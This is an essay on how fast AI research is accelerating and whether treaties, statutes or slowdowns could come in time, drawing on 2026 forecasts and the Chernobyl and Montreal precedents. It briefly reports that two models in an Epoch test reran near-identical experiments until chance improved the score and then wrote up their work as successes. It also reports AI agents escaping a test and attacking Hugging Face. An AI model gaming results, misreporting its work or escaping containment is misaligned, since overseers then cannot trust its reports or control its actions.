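Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' work would have to speed up for the pace of AI progress to double. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into it and how efficient the developers' methods are. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to achieve that doubling. Developing new methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If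 these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, because easy ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster. Anthropic's employees informally report about twelve times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a smaller experiment on a narrower question, found a lower figure. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups had an AI model, the experiment measured the gain from a newer model rather than the whole effect of AI.

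A company can speed up its researchers this much and still need them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's test of whether models could do a whole research project alone. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a better way to refine a trained model, with 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups implied that they had succeeded. Two newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still fell short of it.

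AI is already accelerating research at one leading company, but in October 2026 it could not replace the people who have the ideas and check the results. If it could, the pace might increase much more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces still better AI. The loop speeds up if the growth in AI's research effort outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Based on the limited historical data, it would. If nothing else got in the way after full automation, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

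Other constraints may well hold the loop back. Chan and colleagues name computing power for experiments, scarce data, tasks that resist automation and training runs that take months, though they find the evidence on computing power mixed. But they argue that governments must prepare before the loop is running, because normal policymaking could not keep up with it. The EU gave model providers one year between their first duties and the first possible fine, and at ten times the present pace, developers would make a decade's progress in that year.

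### What forecasters expect

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts for two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" can automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, all the forecasters expected the first in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development, and they put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

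Less than three months before these forecasts, the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the group's model. That report influenced the new forecast more than any other single factor, so the forecast depends heavily on evidence that the forecasters could not see in full.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a later forecast from a 2023 survey, in which the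 median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and skilled general forecasters an 8% chance, that AI would soon compress six years of progress into two.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert, judges none especially reliable, and notes that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. In one recent miss, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. A government would be unwise to plan on 2047, but a plan that works only if everything happens in 2027 would also be fragile.

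### In time for what?

A government can't know whether a rule will come in time until it specifies which event the rule is meant to precede. Mowshowitz points out that people who talk about timelines may mean the arrival of a capability, its first effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, or human extinction. These could be years apart. The next table uses three possible targets, assuming that work on any new measure begins in January 2027 and moves as fast as it did in a comparable case.

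| The rule should come before | When | What could bind by then |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that escape a test and attack other companies | It happened in July 2026 | Nothing new; at most the rules already in force |
| AI that can replace human AI researchers | 2027, in the AI Futures forecast | Laws already passed, executive measures, perhaps a quick state law by January 2028 |
| Superintelligence | 2030, in Patel's forecast | All of these, and a treaty at Montreal's speed by August 2029 |

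If governments began an agreement in January 2027 and it took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, it would not bind anyone until August 2031, after all three forecast dates. Statutes that took as long as the EU's would be only three months faster. If the forecast for 2027 is right, governments will have to rely mostly on powers they already have.

Late rules can still be useful. A reporting law that comes after the first escape can help with later ones, and an agreement on biological safeguards is worth having even if AI has already automated much office work. A limit on training loses more of its value if it comes late, because its purpose is to stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

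### What a slowdown buys

At 14 points a year, the frontier advances 28 points during a 24-month negotiation, as much as the trend rose between September 2024 and September 2026. If the whole field doubled its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, the frontier would advance 56 points. Negotiators who chose a threshold at the start of the talks would sign an agreement about models that nobody still considered advanced.

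Pacing slows AI development rather than speeding up rules and agreements. Suppose a dangerous capability is 14 points away, or a year at the old rate. If every developer works at half speed for twelve months, they cover 7 points. They then return to full speed and cover the other 7 in six months, so the capability arrives after 18 months instead of 12, a delay of six months. If the capability were only 3.5 points away, developers would reach it during the slowdown, after six months instead of three, a delay of just three months.

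The effect of halving the pace of AI development also depends on the starting pace. If METR is right about Anthropic, halving the company's late-2026 pace would only return it to the pace of 2024 and 2025, which many people already considered too fast for governments.

Delaying only one stage of the work gains much less time. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods and refining existing models, and the delayed training run can use what they learn. The company mostly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers. To take an invented figure, if that model would have made research 6% faster, six weeks without it would set research back by 6% of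 42 days, or about two and a half days.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The model also did not predict the acceleration of 2026, so its exact estimate is not very reliable. But the reasoning behind the estimate is sound for any pause during which the rest of the laboratory keeps working.

The waiting period Amodei wants in law does more, because it applies to every new model. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that a rule starting in January 2027 and covering even small improvements would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same model as Lifland and find that the wait would delay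 superintelligence by about four months. With the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted, the delay would be 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Four months is well short of that, and about as long as Washington and Beijing took to get from the May summit to announcing an incident channel. Amodei also proposes an agency with the power to lengthen the wait.

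### Shortening the delay

Much of a treaty's delay comes after signature, and executive agreements can remove part of it. An American president can make some international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in December 2015, and it took effect eleven months later, partly because President Obama joined it on his own authority. President Trump then left it, President Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. The risk that a later president will withdraw is tolerable for a hotline or an exchange of test methods. But if China accepted a limit on training, it would give up something lasting in return for a promise that could end with the next American election.

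A president also needs domestic legal authority to carry out an executive agreement. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could use export law to take a model off the market. It is less clear that the same law would let a president stop a training run inside an American laboratory.

Adjustable thresholds address a different delay, the time a finished rule takes to catch up with the technology. Under the Montreal Protocol, a tighter limit could bind every member six months after a vote, and in that time the frontier of AI would move 7 points on the old trend. A treaty could avoid the vote by scheduling reductions in advance. Scher and colleagues cite a two-thirds yearly fall in required computing power. To match it, a cap of 10^24 FLOP could drop automatically to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. If AI doubled the speed at which methods improve, however,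 the required computing power would fall by eight-ninths a year, and the scheduled caps would soon be too high.

Legislators can also pass a law now that takes effect only when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard indicators of how far AI has automated their research. Anthropic already publishes one, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A statute could, for example, require a waiting period once a company passed 50%. The legislature would then have done its slow work before the rule was needed. Companies would have a reason to report low numbers, so somebody independent would have to check them, which again requires domestic accountability.

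Developing verification tools in advance is the preparation most likely to shorten negotiations. SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), a guest column by Emre Kazim, cites the SALT I agreements on nuclear weapons, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972 after two and a half years of talks. Inspections on Soviet soil were politically unacceptable, so each side relied on its own satellites, which were already in orbit. The nearest equivalents for AI, such as chips that can prove their location, are mostly still designs.

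The employees' statement of July, which has since gathered 1,386 signatures, similarly says that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already require American companies to slow down, and could set this up quickly. Both can be right, because Washington could send officials into American laboratories next month but not into Chinese ones.

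If a dangerous capability is twelve months away and a treaty takes 31 months, as the Montreal Protocol did, developers would have to work at about 39% of their normal speed (12/31) throughout the negotiations to delay the capability until the treaty is finished. If only American developers slowed down, their seven-month lead over China would run out in less than a year, with some 20 months of negotiation left. A domestic slowdown could last long enough to reach a simple interim deal with Beijing, and the two governments could then slow development together while they negotiated the rest.

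### Does it take a crisis?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will do any of this without a crisis. Like Leicht, they see no incentive for the United States to accept a treaty, and they think China cannot accept outside access to its developers' model weights and training. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse for governments than agreement. It would make leaders decide faster and weaken the people who normally block a deal. In Putnam's terms, this would widen several countries' win-sets at once.

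After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September. It took effect in October, six months after the explosion. No treaty in the first table came close to that speed. But the convention dealt with warnings, one of the easier forms of coordination. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994 and took effect in 1996, ten years after the accident. There was a similar gap after the financial crisis of 2008. Governments created the Financial Stability Board within months, but the Basel III rules on bank capital didn't begin to apply until 2013.

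After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, governments quickly took the steps that required them to give up the least, as they had after Chernobyl. By the end of September, the United States and China had announced an incident channel, six American companies had promised to hire auditors, and the EU had sent its first formal questions to developers. By early December, Congress had passed no frontier AI law, and neither Washington nor Beijing had accepted a limit on training.

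That pattern fits the Chatham House argument, but other facts do not. The export-control directive against Anthropic, the strongest measure of the year, came in June, before the attack. It responded to what a model could do rather than to harm it had done. American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI channels in May. So governments sometimes act on foresight, at least when an executive can act alone. The EU's questions also support the paper's claim that crisis responses work best when they can draw on existing institutions. The AI Office could write to OpenAI in August because legislators had given it the power two years earlier.

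Believers in the crisis theory can say that the July shock was too small, since nobody was physically hurt. That may be true, but the theory is uncomfortable to rely on because a shock large enough to produce a limit on training might kill many people or involve a system that nobody can switch off. It could also worsen rivalry if each government suspected the other of causing it. Wilkinson and colleagues do not wish for a crisis, and they treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a shock can also produce bad governance.

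They advise preparing treaties "off the shelf", agreeing on unacceptable risks beforehand, and giving the state testing institutes formal powers for an emergency. Chatham House suggests that drafters could start now and leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments want to bring a text into force. That would make drafting easier, but Baruch and Gromyko failed to agree on those same questions in 1946. Leaders would have to settle them during the crisis, while developers kept working. Even if they took only six months, as governments did after Chernobyl, the frontier would advance 7 points on the old trend, or 14 if the whole field had reached Anthropic's late-2026 pace.
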